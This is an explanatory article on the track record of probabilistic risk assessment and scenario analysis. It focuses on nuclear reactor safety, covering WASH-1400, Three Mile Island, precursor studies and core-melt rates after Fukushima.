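# The track record of probabilistic and scenario-based assessment of technological catastrophe

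## Two methods of assessment and how to judge their record

Probabilistic risk assessment and scenario analysis are two ways of judging the danger of catastrophes that have happened rarely or never. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways a system can fail, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and combine the estimates. In scenario analysis, planners describe a course of events in some detail and use it to test a design, a plan or an assumption, usually without saying how likely it is. Governments and companies have used both methods for decades, on reactors, spacecraft, asteroids, pandemics and oil prices, and people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence now use them too. They have no past AI catastrophe to check their estimates against, but in the older fields enough time has passed to compare some assessments with what happened.

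### The risk triplet

PRA practitioners usually use the definition of risk from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which defines a risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The risk is the complete list of triplets (s, p, x), each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence.

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certain death of one person both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of that much damage or worse. Because nobody knows the true curve, they asked for a family of curves, one for each degree of confidence.

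### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts draw two kinds of diagram to fill in the list. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first mishap and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails.

Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone if normal cooling is lost. (The figures here are invented.) The fault tree starts from "no backup cooling". This requires both pumps to fail, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. Each pump fails if its motor does not start or its valve sticks, so the analyst joins those two causes with an OR gate. Small probabilities under an OR gate roughly add, so 6 in 10,000 for the motor and 4 in 10,000 for the valve give one failure in 1,000 demands for each pump. Probabilities under an AND gate multiply, so the two pumps together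 seem to fail once in a million demands.

The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the textbook exception of two pumps that both fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, it enters the tree through an OR gate just below the top, and the chance of losing both pumps becomes 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about 1 in 9,900. That is roughly a hundred times the result of multiplication alone, even though only one in ten of each pump's failures has the shared cause. If the same mechanic services all the pumps, adding a third identical one would not help much, because it would cut the independent part to one in a billion but leave the common-cause part at 1 in 10,000.

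The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, faced this problem in the 1960s. According to Bartel, a contractor estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lowest probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the present age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC did not believe the estimate and attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

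An event tree for the same reactor begins with the loss of normal cooling, say once in ten years. If either backup pump works, the core is not damaged. If both fail, which has a probability of 0.0001, operators can still open a valve to let water run down from a tank, and they fail to do so one time in a hundred. The frequency of core damage along this branch is therefore 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or once in ten million years of operation. Without the shared cause of pump failure, the estimate would have been once in a billion years. The last branch is whether the containment building holds. If it leaks one time in ten, the result is two triplets, a ruined plant at about 9 in 100 million per year and a radioactive release at 1 in 100 million. A full PRA repeats this for hundreds of starting events and adds up the branches that end in a damaged core. The sum is the core damage frequency, the expected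 number of such accidents per reactor per year.

Even a perfect calculation covers only the paths to failure that analysts included, and nobody can show that they included every important one. This is called the completeness problem. General Electric encountered it early, at the plutonium-producing reactors it ran at Hanford in Washington State. In 1953 its statistics director there proposed calculating the probability of disaster from chains of small malfunctions. Within eight months, Bartel reports, the company found it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure.

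Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category for every scenario nobody has thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. They also pointed out that missing scenarios are no argument against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same problem. Both points are fair, but the estimate for "other" is not based on engineering analysis. It depends on how long the technology has operated without such an event and on what the analyst believed beforehand. When the technology is young, the analyst's prior beliefs mostly determine the estimate.

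### What people do with scenarios

Every PRA contains scenarios, since a scenario is the first member of each triplet. The two methods therefore differ in how people use the scenarios. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that assessment needs both scenarios and estimates, because estimates alone miss parts of the risk and scenarios alone do not help people weigh one danger against another. In all five industries they compared, among them nuclear power, aviation and finance, they found probabilistic assessment alongside fixed requirements for specified events.

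Scenarios that stand outside a PRA come in three kinds, and each needs its own test.

One method is to specify a severe case that somebody must build or plan for. For reactors this is the design-basis accident, which the NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems needed for public safety. Engineers chose these accidents by judgement. In Bartel's examples, the AEC counted the loss of outside electric power as credible, but not a meteor strike on the plant. The British government's equivalent is the reasonable worst-case scenario, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes as the "worst plausible manifestation" of a risk. Words like "plausible" and "credible" imply a probability without stating it. In their university lecture slides, *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand therefore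 distinguish the worst credible accident from the worst one that is physically possible, regardless of likelihood.

Some planners state probabilities. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a 5–25% chance of a catastrophic pandemic, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains that such a figure is the chance of the worst case happening at least once in the assessment period. A milder pandemic would therefore not count as the event assessed.

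Another kind is the exploratory set, in which planners write several contrasting futures and ask how their strategy would fare in each. Pierre Wack's group did this at the oil company Shell in the 1970s. At most one of the futures can come true, so the others do not count as failures. The set should be judged by whether it included the development that turned out to be important and whether reading it changed managers' decisions.

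The exercise is a rehearsal in which officials or experts respond to a scenario while the organisers feed in new events. Its findings concern people and institutions, such as who lacks the authority to close a school or which equipment runs out first. An exercise can therefore reveal a weakness in a health service even if its imaginary virus is unlike a real one.

### Why rare events are hard to score

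A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But an analyst who expects one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) may work an entire career without seeing an event that helps test the estimate.

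The Poisson formula shows how little we can learn from a short accident record. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rate × exposure). For example, a hundred reactors running for thirty years have an exposure of 3,000 reactor-years.

| True rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one accident in 3,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
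| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

If no accident happens, estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million both look reasonable, although they differ by a factor of a hundred. If one accident happens, the estimate of 1 in a million becomes very hard to defend, while the accident would be only mildly unlikely under the estimate of 1 in 10,000. The formula also slightly overstates how much the data can show, because reactors differ, operators modify them after mishaps, and one earthquake can strike several on the same site.

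A related rule estimates how high the true rate might be when no event has occurred. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, this limit is about 3/n after n trials without an event. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) note in *The First Positive* that for n above 30 this agrees with the exact 95% limit to the nearest percentage point. After 3,000 reactor-years without an accident, the limit is 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Lowering it to 1 in a million by experience alone would require 400 reactors to run for 7,500 years without an accident.

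People often misread this upper limit as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives a limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts from that figure, with a reasonable allowance for doubt, gets a best estimate of 0.022%, about eighty times lower than the limit. Data on the old agent make this possible, but for a technology with no close counterpart, the starting figure is itself in dispute.

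The high figure is also not always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the best estimate gave 5.3%, so the "conservative" input made the danger look about a third as large. When high inputs all raise the final estimate, they overstate the danger instead, and Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that this pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits. The warning applies directly to a PRA, which combines a long chain of probabilities.

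Analysts can partly make up for the rarity of catastrophes with two other kinds of data. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, so analysts can check the failure rates at the bottom of a fault tree even when the top event has never occurred. They can also study precursors, which are real events that would have become catastrophes if one or more further safeguards had failed. Neither source shows that the tree is complete or that its author has found all the shared causes of failure.

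### Four yardsticks

With so little to be learned from the outcome alone, it makes sense to judge an assessment on four counts.

- Was the number right? This applies only where somebody gave one, and for rare events the best available answer is usually "within a factor of ten" or "far too low".
- Did the assessors identify the important causes? An estimate can land near the truth because two errors cancelled, and an analyst can describe the fatal sequence exactly while getting its frequency wrong. For anyone deciding what to repair, the causes matter more than the total.
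- Did they state their uncertainty fairly? A range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 is a different claim from a bare 1 in 10,000, and more data can vindicate the one while refuting the other.
- Did anyone act on the result? Kaplan and Garrick held that the purpose of risk analysis is always to inform a decision. An accurate report that nobody used has failed at that, though the fault may lie with its readers.

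A scenario without odds cannot be judged on numerical accuracy, so it is easy to overrate. The two methods can be compared fairly only on whether they identified the right causes.

Hindsight distorts all four judgements. After an accident, a reader will nearly always find an entry resembling it in a long list of hazards. The fair test is how specific that entry was, how high the assessors ranked it, and how many other entries looked just as alarming before the accident.

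The choice of cases also distorts judgments of the record. Historians write about the assessments that preceded a disaster or seemed to foretell one, and few people study the estimate for a plant where nothing went wrong. If a hundred teams each correctly put the chance of catastrophe for their own system at 1%, and the systems fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. The inquiry into that failure will find that the team had put the chance at 1%, and the team will look overconfident even though its estimate was right. People still discuss certain reactors, shuttles and pandemics because of their outcomes, so a tally of these cases will make assessors as a group look worse than they were.

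Some warnings also prevent what they predict. If an analyst finds that one mechanic services both pumps, and the operator then hires a second mechanic, an accident becomes less likely and the original estimate no longer applies to the plant. After twenty years without an accident, the analyst looks like an alarmist. But analysts whose warnings were wrong can also claim that they prevented an accident. The claim is credible only when someone can name the change that followed the warning, show that the warning prompted it, and explain how it would have stopped the accident.

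## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a worst-case reactor accident for members of Congress drafting a liability law. Their report, WASH-740, assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that its emergency cooling and containment building then failed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the result as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The scientists did not calculate how likely such an accident was. Instead, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

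Opponents of nuclear power quoted the estimate of 3,400 deaths for years. When a congressional committee asked for an update in 1964, the estimate rose to perhaps 45,000 because the new reactors were larger. The AEC also wanted a probability for such an accident. It obtained two estimates but published neither. Planning Research Corporation, working from a short operating record, put the upper limit at one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second was the estimate of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion that the AEC did not believe. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 200,000, although they do not strictly contradict each other, since the first was only an upper limit.

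Regulators could manage without estimating the probability of a major accident as long as engineers expected the containment building to hold. In 1966 reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a melted core might break through it. From then on, as the laboratory director Alvin Weinberg put it, reactor safety became "probabilistic". Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident and one in 10 million for any single sequence leading to one, though checking either would take generations of operation. Manufacturers' estimates easily met such goals. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense". Experts in three countries estimated the chance at between one in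 100 and one in 10,000.

### How Rasmussen's team built the estimate

In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to plan a study that would estimate both probabilities and consequences. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC's leaders were more eager, because they hoped the result would supersede WASH-740. Rasmussen directed the work part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it day to day. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million, and became known by its report number, WASH-1400.

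Engineers already had fault trees, which Bell Labs had devised in 1962 for the US missile programme. Wellock considers the study's main innovation to be combining them with event trees. The team drew an event tree for each kind of initial mishap, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and took the probability at each branch from a fault tree for the relevant safety system. The fault trees used failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, and estimated rates of error by operators and maintenance crews. The team then combined the possible releases with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations, to estimate deaths and damage. The detailed analysis covered two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which represented the hundred or so plants the country expected to have by 1980.

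The AEC's commissioners had approved the full study in May 1973 after Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. He had done little fault-tree work by then. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. The NRC's final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), put it at about 1 in 20,000, fifty times the figure regulators were used to. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt somewhere in the country each year.

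The much higher estimate did not alarm the agency because the team also found that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people within about a year at 1 in 3 million per reactor per year. The worst accident it considered would kill 3,300 people in that time, with a probability of about one in a billion. WASH-740 had estimated almost the same death toll without assigning it a probability.

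The team also found, surprisingly, that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most to the total. Regulators had worried most about the rupture of a large pipe or of the reactor vessel, but vessel failure added almost nothing. A small leak is much more frequent than a severed main pipe, and it can do just as much damage to the core if the safeguards fail.

Few people outside the field read past the executive summary that the NRC published with the report, which compared reactors with other dangers. According to the summary, a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteor striking an American city, and the probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five in either direction. The summary acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but said the team was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change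 the total risk.

### The Lewis Committee

After Representative Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study's summary, the agency appointed seven reviewers in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, chosen to represent a wide range of views on nuclear safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged fault-tree and event-tree analysis sound and said the NRC should use it more widely. They could not determine whether the study's probabilities were high or low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow and believed that in general they were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much.

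The reviewers found errors in both directions and could not determine which had the larger effect. The Reactor Safety Study had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which made its risk estimates too low. But it had also made cautious assumptions out of regulatory habit and given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the estimates too high. The reviewers had in mind a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, between the study's draft and final report. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling, but operators kept the core covered by using other pumps. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study had concluded.

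Their harshest criticism was of the presentation. They wrote that the executive summary was "a poor description of the contents of the report", did not adequately show the uncertainty or the full consequences of an accident, and had "lent itself to misuse". The main report was so hard to follow that outside experts could not review it properly.

One of the seven, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, wrote in a footnote that he doubted the method could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. When the study appeared, American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which by the 3/n rule excludes only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

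In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues also made a criticism that later looked prescient. The study had identified small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) as important contributors to the risk, but they said that neither the research nor the regulatory side of the NRC had adequately reflected this in its priorities.

The NRC accepted the review. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. They also supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Staff could use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could send out copies only with the Lewis report attached. This was a reasonable reading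 of the review, but Tom Murley, later the NRC's director of reactor regulation, recalled a "chilling effect on the staff", according to the agency's blog post *The Reactor Safety Study*.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, sixty-nine days after the policy statement, the main feedwater pumps stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. These pumps supply water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open and let cooling water drain out. The operators did not realise the valve was open. They cut back the emergency cooling pumps, which had started as designed, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

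The accident began with a transient, became a small leak and ended in a melt because of human error. Rasmussen's team had ranked all three high. Lewis and colleagues had picked out the same three causes six months before the accident and had complained that the NRC was neglecting them, so the match is not just hindsight. The study does not deserve credit for predicting the exact sequence, because the team had examined one plant built by Westinghouse and one by General Electric, and Babcock & Wilcox built the reactor at Three Mile Island. The ranking also had not prompted enough changes to prevent the accident.

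The design-basis approach has a more mixed record than this comparison suggests. It centred on the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, and regulators required important safety systems to keep working despite any single failure. At Three Mile Island the break was small, and several things went wrong together. General Electric had already objected in the 1960s that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Studying only the large break would not have shown that operators might switch off a working safeguard.

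But General Electric also concluded that the AEC should rely on highly redundant emergency cooling and require less of the containment building. One of its executives mocked the agency's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that General Electric undervalued independent lines of defence of different kinds. The AEC softened its containment rules but kept them. In 1979 people defeated the emergency cooling despite its redundancy, and the containment protected the public. Planning for the design-basis accident had directed attention to the wrong sequence of events, but it had also led to a strong building whose protection did not depend on anyone foreseeing the actual sequence.

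After the accident, official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and the NRC began to apply the study's findings in its regulations. By 1982 its chairman was describing probabilistic risk assessment as important to licensing, inspection and research.

### The estimate against 432 reactor-years

From 1969 to 1979, American commercial reactors ran for a total of 432 reactor-years, and one reactor melted down. The table applies the Poisson formula to that exposure. The last two rows use figures from a study of near-accidents that the NRC sponsored after 1979.

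| Source of the rate | Rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 432 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' customary figure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Reactor Safety Study, five times higher | 1 in 4,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Precursor study, low end | 1.7 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Precursor study, high end | 4.5 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 86% |

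On this evidence, one in a million is very hard to defend, and 1 in 20,000 looks too low. If the true rate was higher by a factor of five, the study's stated uncertainty, the accident was unlikely but not astonishing. We can't conclude much more from a single event. Given one accident in 432 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 78 per reactor-year. The final estimate of 1 in 20,000 is just outside that interval, and the draft's estimate is almost exactly at its lower end.

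Even that mild verdict depends on which reactors are counted. By the time the precursor study appeared in 1982, reactors outside the communist countries had run for about 1,500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 7%, so a single melt would not discredit the estimate. Stopping the American count in the year of the accident also makes the record look worse than it would a few years later. But the precursor study's success in the table does not count in its favor, because the study calculated its rate from data that included Three Mile Island.

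### Counting precursors

Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the NRC analyse real mishaps with the same methods as hypothetical ones. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) did this for 1969 to 1979. Operators have to report equipment failures and unusual events to the regulator, and about 19,400 such reports had accumulated. Reviewers read the abstracts and selected reports in which, for example, a safety system had failed when needed, two or more things had failed together, or the plant had lost all outside power. They kept 529 reports and, after looking more closely at each plant's design, identified 169 precursors among them.

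For each precursor, the analysts drew an event tree and estimated how likely severe core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong. If a mishap had begun, they multiplied the failure probabilities of the remaining safeguards. If a test had found that a safety system had failed, they assumed it had been out of action for half the time since the previous test and calculated the chance of a mishap that required it in that period. In a hypothetical case where tests are a month apart, mishaps requiring the system occur three times a year, and the remaining backups fail one time in ten, the result is 1/24 × 3 × 0.1, or a little over 1%. The analysts also allowed for repairs, assuming a 90% chance of success if operators could fix the fault quickly from the control room and 50% if someone had to go to the equipment. They classified 52 precursors as significant, using a threshold of about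 1 in 1,000.

The frequency of core damage is then roughly the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of reactor-years. Three events account for most of the sum. Three Mile Island counts as 1, the Browns Ferry fire as 0.39, and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California, which dried out a steam generator, as 0.25. Together they come to 1.64, which over 432 reactor-years gives 3.8 per 1,000. Minarick and Kukielka gave a range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The comparison is a little unfair, since "severe core damage" is a wider category than a melt.

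Many of their estimates for individual systems and starting events agreed with those of the Reactor Safety Study within a factor of ten. One important exception was the backup feedwater system of pressurised-water reactors, which closed valves had blocked at Three Mile Island. According to *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), the Reactor Safety Study estimated that this system would fail about once in 27,000 demands, and at worst once in 3,300, while the event reports suggested about once in 900.

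The descriptions of these failures help explain the gap. At the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1974, three backup pumps failed to start in a test, which the report attributed to overtightened packings (the seals around moving parts) and a faulty controller. At Point Beach and Kewaunee, both in Wisconsin, clogged strainers had cut off the water. These are common-cause failures, which the Lewis Committee had rightly said the study handled poorly, and here the stated range did not include the later estimate. But the reliability of backup feedwater systems also varied by up to a hundredfold between plants, so part of the gap may come from using one plant to represent the rest.

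About 38% of the significant precursors involved human error. The analysts found no clear difference between old and new plants or between manufacturers.

### The industry's objections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, replied within months. It concluded that the precursor study had overestimated the frequency of core damage by a factor of thirty, according to an NRC staff memo (1983). Dividing the published range by thirty gives about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 7,000, close to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

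Part of the reduction came from INPO giving credit for improvements that followed Three Mile Island and other mishaps. Its figure therefore describes reactors after the repairs, while Minarick and Kukielka had estimated the risk before them. Purple (1982), the NRC official who sent the precursor study to licensing boards, made a similar allowance in *Board Notification*, writing that required changes should remove about 85% of the risk. That would lower the published range to between 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 1,500, still well above the 1975 estimate.

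Another part of the reduction is harder to accept. INPO extended the reactor-years into 1982 but did not add any precursors from the extra years, which can only lower the rate. The follow-up study, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, lists 58 for 1980 and 1981 alone.

INPO's better objection was that the event trees were too simple and ignored equipment that operators could have used. The Browns Ferry fire shows how much the estimates depend on whether that equipment is included. Basin and colleagues give the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the loss of each cooling function.

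| Function | Precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping in water at high pressure | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Pumping in water at low pressure | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The errors multiply, though none of these gaps is enormous. Minarick and Kukielka put the chance that the fire would have destroyed the core at 39%, and INPO put it below 0.4%. The main disagreement was over a small pump that normally serves the control rods and that ran throughout the fire. Basin and colleagues report that opening one valve would have raised its flow to about 225 gallons a minute, and about 218 would have kept the core covered. The operators got water in another way and did not open the valve. Neither group had data to show whether operators under stress would have thought of the valve if that had failed. Operators at Three Mile Island turned off pumps they needed, which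 is a reason to be cautious about assuming that they would have.

INPO also objected to adding a real accident to the probabilities of accidents that had not happened. Basin and colleagues defended the addition as an established statistical technique, but advised treating the total as an indicator of past performance rather than an absolute frequency. They had more confidence in the ranking of events. They worked for Science Applications, the company that had done much of the precursor study, so their criticism of its headline figure carries some weight. William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran the study, had also acknowledged in its preface that the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

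The utilities' research institute, EPRI, defended the 1975 figures. In a report that Science Applications also prepared, it argued that the Reactor Safety Study was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of twelve, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. If 1 in 20,000 was twelve times too high, the chance of at least one melt in 432 reactor-years was about 0.2%, and Three Mile Island was very bad luck. EPRI's upper limit is easier to believe, because at four times the study's rate the chance is 8%.

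*WASH-1400* (1981), a later paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reached the same factor of four by comparing the prediction with the experience of American, foreign and US Navy reactors. It disputed the Lewis Committee's phrase "greatly understated". Yet EPRI itself had calculated that the Reactor Safety Study's error bars were too small by a factor of thirteen, which seems large enough to justify the phrase, so critics and defenders had reached similar results on the uncertainty, at least.

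### The same two plants fifteen years later

The NRC repeated the exercise in the late 1980s with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that again included Surry and Peach Bottom. The chapter on core damage in the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses* reports lower median estimates than the 1975 study at both plants, more clearly at Peach Bottom, but the old and new ranges overlapped considerably. The comparison was between two calculations, so it could not show that the first had been right. The NRC attributed the lower estimates partly to new equipment and procedures at the plants and partly to better methods, which removed some cautious assumptions but also revealed some failures that Rasmussen's team had not recognised.

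At Surry these influences had opposite effects. Analysts had learned that the seals on the main coolant pumps could fail and leak, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the operators had also connected the emergency water systems of the plant's two reactors, so that each could supply the other, and the estimated core damage from small leaks fell substantially. The 1990 total alone therefore could not show whether an analyst in 1975 had been wrong about the leaks or right to worry about them.

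NUREG-1150 treated uncertainty more carefully than its predecessors. Its 90% ranges spanned a factor of ten to a hundred, and it advised caution with any frequency below 1 in 100,000 because the analysis might have left out some events. It also ranked the causes of accidents differently. In 1975, accidents involving a loss of coolant had dominated at Surry, and failures to shut down or to remove heat over the long term had dominated at Peach Bottom. In NUREG-1150, the largest contributor from failures inside the plant at both sites was station blackout, in which a reactor loses outside power and its emergency generators also fail.

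## Reactor risk figures against later accidents, including Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake and the tsunami it caused left the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan without outside power and flooded 12 of its 13 emergency generators. This was a station blackout, a type of accident that NUREG-1150 had ranked highly. Three reactors melted down. By the end of that year the world's power reactors had run for almost 15,000 reactor-years, 34 times the American total at the time of Three Mile Island. Researchers could now divide the number of accidents by reactor-years to estimate how often cores melt, without drawing a fault tree.

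### Counting melted cores

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018), which describes the method at greater length, lists the four accidents used: a power reactor near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima, which they counted once. These occurred over 14,766 reactor-years. Dividing by four gives 3,692. The published figure seems to come from rounding the rate to 0.00027 before inverting it, so its last digits are not meaningful. Because there were so few accidents, the 95% interval is wide, from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442. For 443 reactors, the central estimate implies three more core melts in 25 years.

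Rose and Sweeting concluded that core melts were much more frequent than earlier risk assessments had predicted. This is true of most of the assessments, but the plant averages Rose and Sweeting list range from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 2,900, so at least one team had predicted a rate as high as the one observed.

They left out the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, where the reactor made plutonium for weapons, and several accidents at experimental reactors. This is reasonable because the denominator also excludes those reactors' operating time. Researchers disagree more about how much fuel has to melt for an accident to count. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, included three partial melts, among them one of 50 kg of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, treated melts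 of less than 1% of the core as near misses, and concluded that the fuel in one of Raju's three cases had overheated without melting. The table compares these counts. Its last row leaves out everything before 1981, a period when reactors were new and operators inexperienced.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Fukushima as one accident | Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial melts included (Raju) | 15,247 | 6, or 1 in 2,541 | 8, or 1 in 1,906 |
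| Rose and Sweeting's list | 14,766 | 4, or 1 in 3,700 | 6, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Large melts only (Wheatley and colleagues) | about 15,000 | 3, or 1 in 5,000 | 5, or 1 in 3,000 |
| Large melts since 1981 | about 13,200 | 2, or 1 in 6,600 | 4, or 1 in 3,300 |

Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three depends on what is being estimated. Raju counted three because each reactor contributes its own years to the denominator, which is correct for estimating the expected number of ruined cores. Rose and Sweeting counted one because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and the Poisson formula assumes independent accidents. Their count is the better one for a confidence interval, since three reactors flooded by the same wave provide little more evidence than one. The choice matters less than the dispute suggests, because all eight rates in the table lie within a factor of 3.5 of each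 other, while the statistical uncertainty around a count of four spans a ninefold range.

The record is good enough to reject an average core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years over the whole history, but an average of 1 in 10,000, the international guideline for existing plants, is quite believable. If every reactor had met that guideline, the chance of three or more independent accidents like Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 19%. The chance falls to 4% at the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000, and to 0.05% at 1 in 100,000. The total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, without another accident on that scale, which lowers Rose and Sweeting's rate to about 1 in 5,000.

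### Evidence from smaller accidents

Too few reactor cores have melted to show whether reactors have become safer, so some researchers also use smaller accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, collected 216 events from the whole industry, including fuel plants and waste stores, and measured each by its cost. Events costing at least $20 million became less frequent after Chernobyl and then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year. But the worst events became more expensive, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together account for 84% of the total damage. The researchers estimated that, with 388 reactors running, there was a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

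A rough version of the calculation shows where the range comes from. At 0.003 events per reactor per year, 388 reactors have about 1.2 events a year that cost more than $20 million. An earlier version of the study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), found that costs since 1980 follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of events costing more than x is (x / $20 million)^−α, with α between 0.5 and 0.6. The 2016 study puts the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion. If α is 0.55, one event in 143 is at least that expensive, and the chance of at least one reaches 50% after 85 years. It reaches 50% after 54 years if α is 0.5, and after 134 years if α is 0.6. The forecast for the worst accidents therefore depends heavily on an exponent fitted mostly to much smaller ones, half of which cost less than $77 million.

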